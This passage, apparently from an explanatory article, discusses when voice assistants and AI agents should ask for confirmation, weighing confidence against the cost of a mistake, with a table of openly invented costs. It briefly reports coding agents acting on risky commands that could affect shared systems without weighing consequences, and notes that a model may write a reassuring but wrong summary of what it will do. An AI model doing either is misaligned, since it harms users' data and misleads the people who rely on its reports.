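Training the two systems on different data should reduce such shared errors, but Bispham could not measure by how much. Multiplying the two error rates therefore gives only a guess at how often both systems fail together, and that guess will be too low if they tend to make the same mistakes.

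After a disagreement, the system can ask the user instead of blocking the command, so a genuine customer is delayed by a few seconds rather than refused.

### Confirmation matched to the consequence

Asking about everything would make an assistant tiresome, so the question should depend on what a mistake would cost. If p is the probability that the system has the right reading, it should act without asking when

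(1 − p) × cost of a wrong action < cost of asking.

In this table, one unit is the nuisance of answering one question. The other costs are invented.

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost when p is 95% | p needed to skip the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light | 2 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Add an item to a shopping list | 5 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Delete files permanently | 500 | 25 | 99.8% |
| Pay a bill | 1,000 | 50 | 99.9% |

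When the assistant is 95 per cent confident, it should turn on the light and add the leeks, but ask before deleting files or paying a bill. The coding agents barely took the consequences of a mistake into account, acting almost as often when it could spread to a shared system as when it could not.

The rule works only if p is reliable, and it isn't when a system is confidently wrong. For payments and permanent deletions, it is therefore safer to ask for confirmation every time, however high the score.

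A confirmation question also has to show which reading the system chose, and repeating the user's words often doesn't do that. "Shall I add leeks to your list?" sounds the same as the version with "leaks", so a voice assistant would need to add "the vegetable" or show the word on a screen. Similarly, "Shall I delete the files in the folder that you made yesterday?" is as ambiguous as the original instruction, whereas "Shall I delete notes.txt, budget.xlsx and logo.png?" shows which files the system would delete. That list should come from the command the agent is about to run, since a model that misread the instruction may also write a reassuring but wrong summary.

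Users may not pay attention to a confirmation question. Carlini and colleagues cite several studies in which people ignored security warnings, and saw little reason to expect better of voice notifications. Alexa asked the Oregon couple two questions aloud, and apparently neither of them noticed. Both are imperfect evidence about someone who has just asked for a payment and is waiting for the answer, because that person has a reason to listen. They have less reason if the assistant has already asked them to confirm every command for a light that day, so asking rarely probably makes each question more effective.

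NIST's guidelines require a separate act, such as pressing a button, when a biometric check doesn't show that a person meant to sign in. For example, a phone camera may capture the owner's face while the owner is doing something else. The rule doesn't cover voice commands, but they have the same problem, because a microphone also picks up people who are talking to each other. Requiring a tap on a phone would have stopped the Oregon message, because nobody would have tapped. It would also shut out some of the people who benefit most from voice control, including those who can't easily use their hands, unless they had another way to confirm.

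A confirmation tap still fails if the user approves without reading. For fraudulent websites, NIST asks for protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in. The nearest equivalent for a misread command is to make the action reversible. If the agent moves the three files to a bin that keeps them for a month, the harm from a mistake might fall from 500 units to 5, and an agent that is 95 per cent confident would no longer need to ask.
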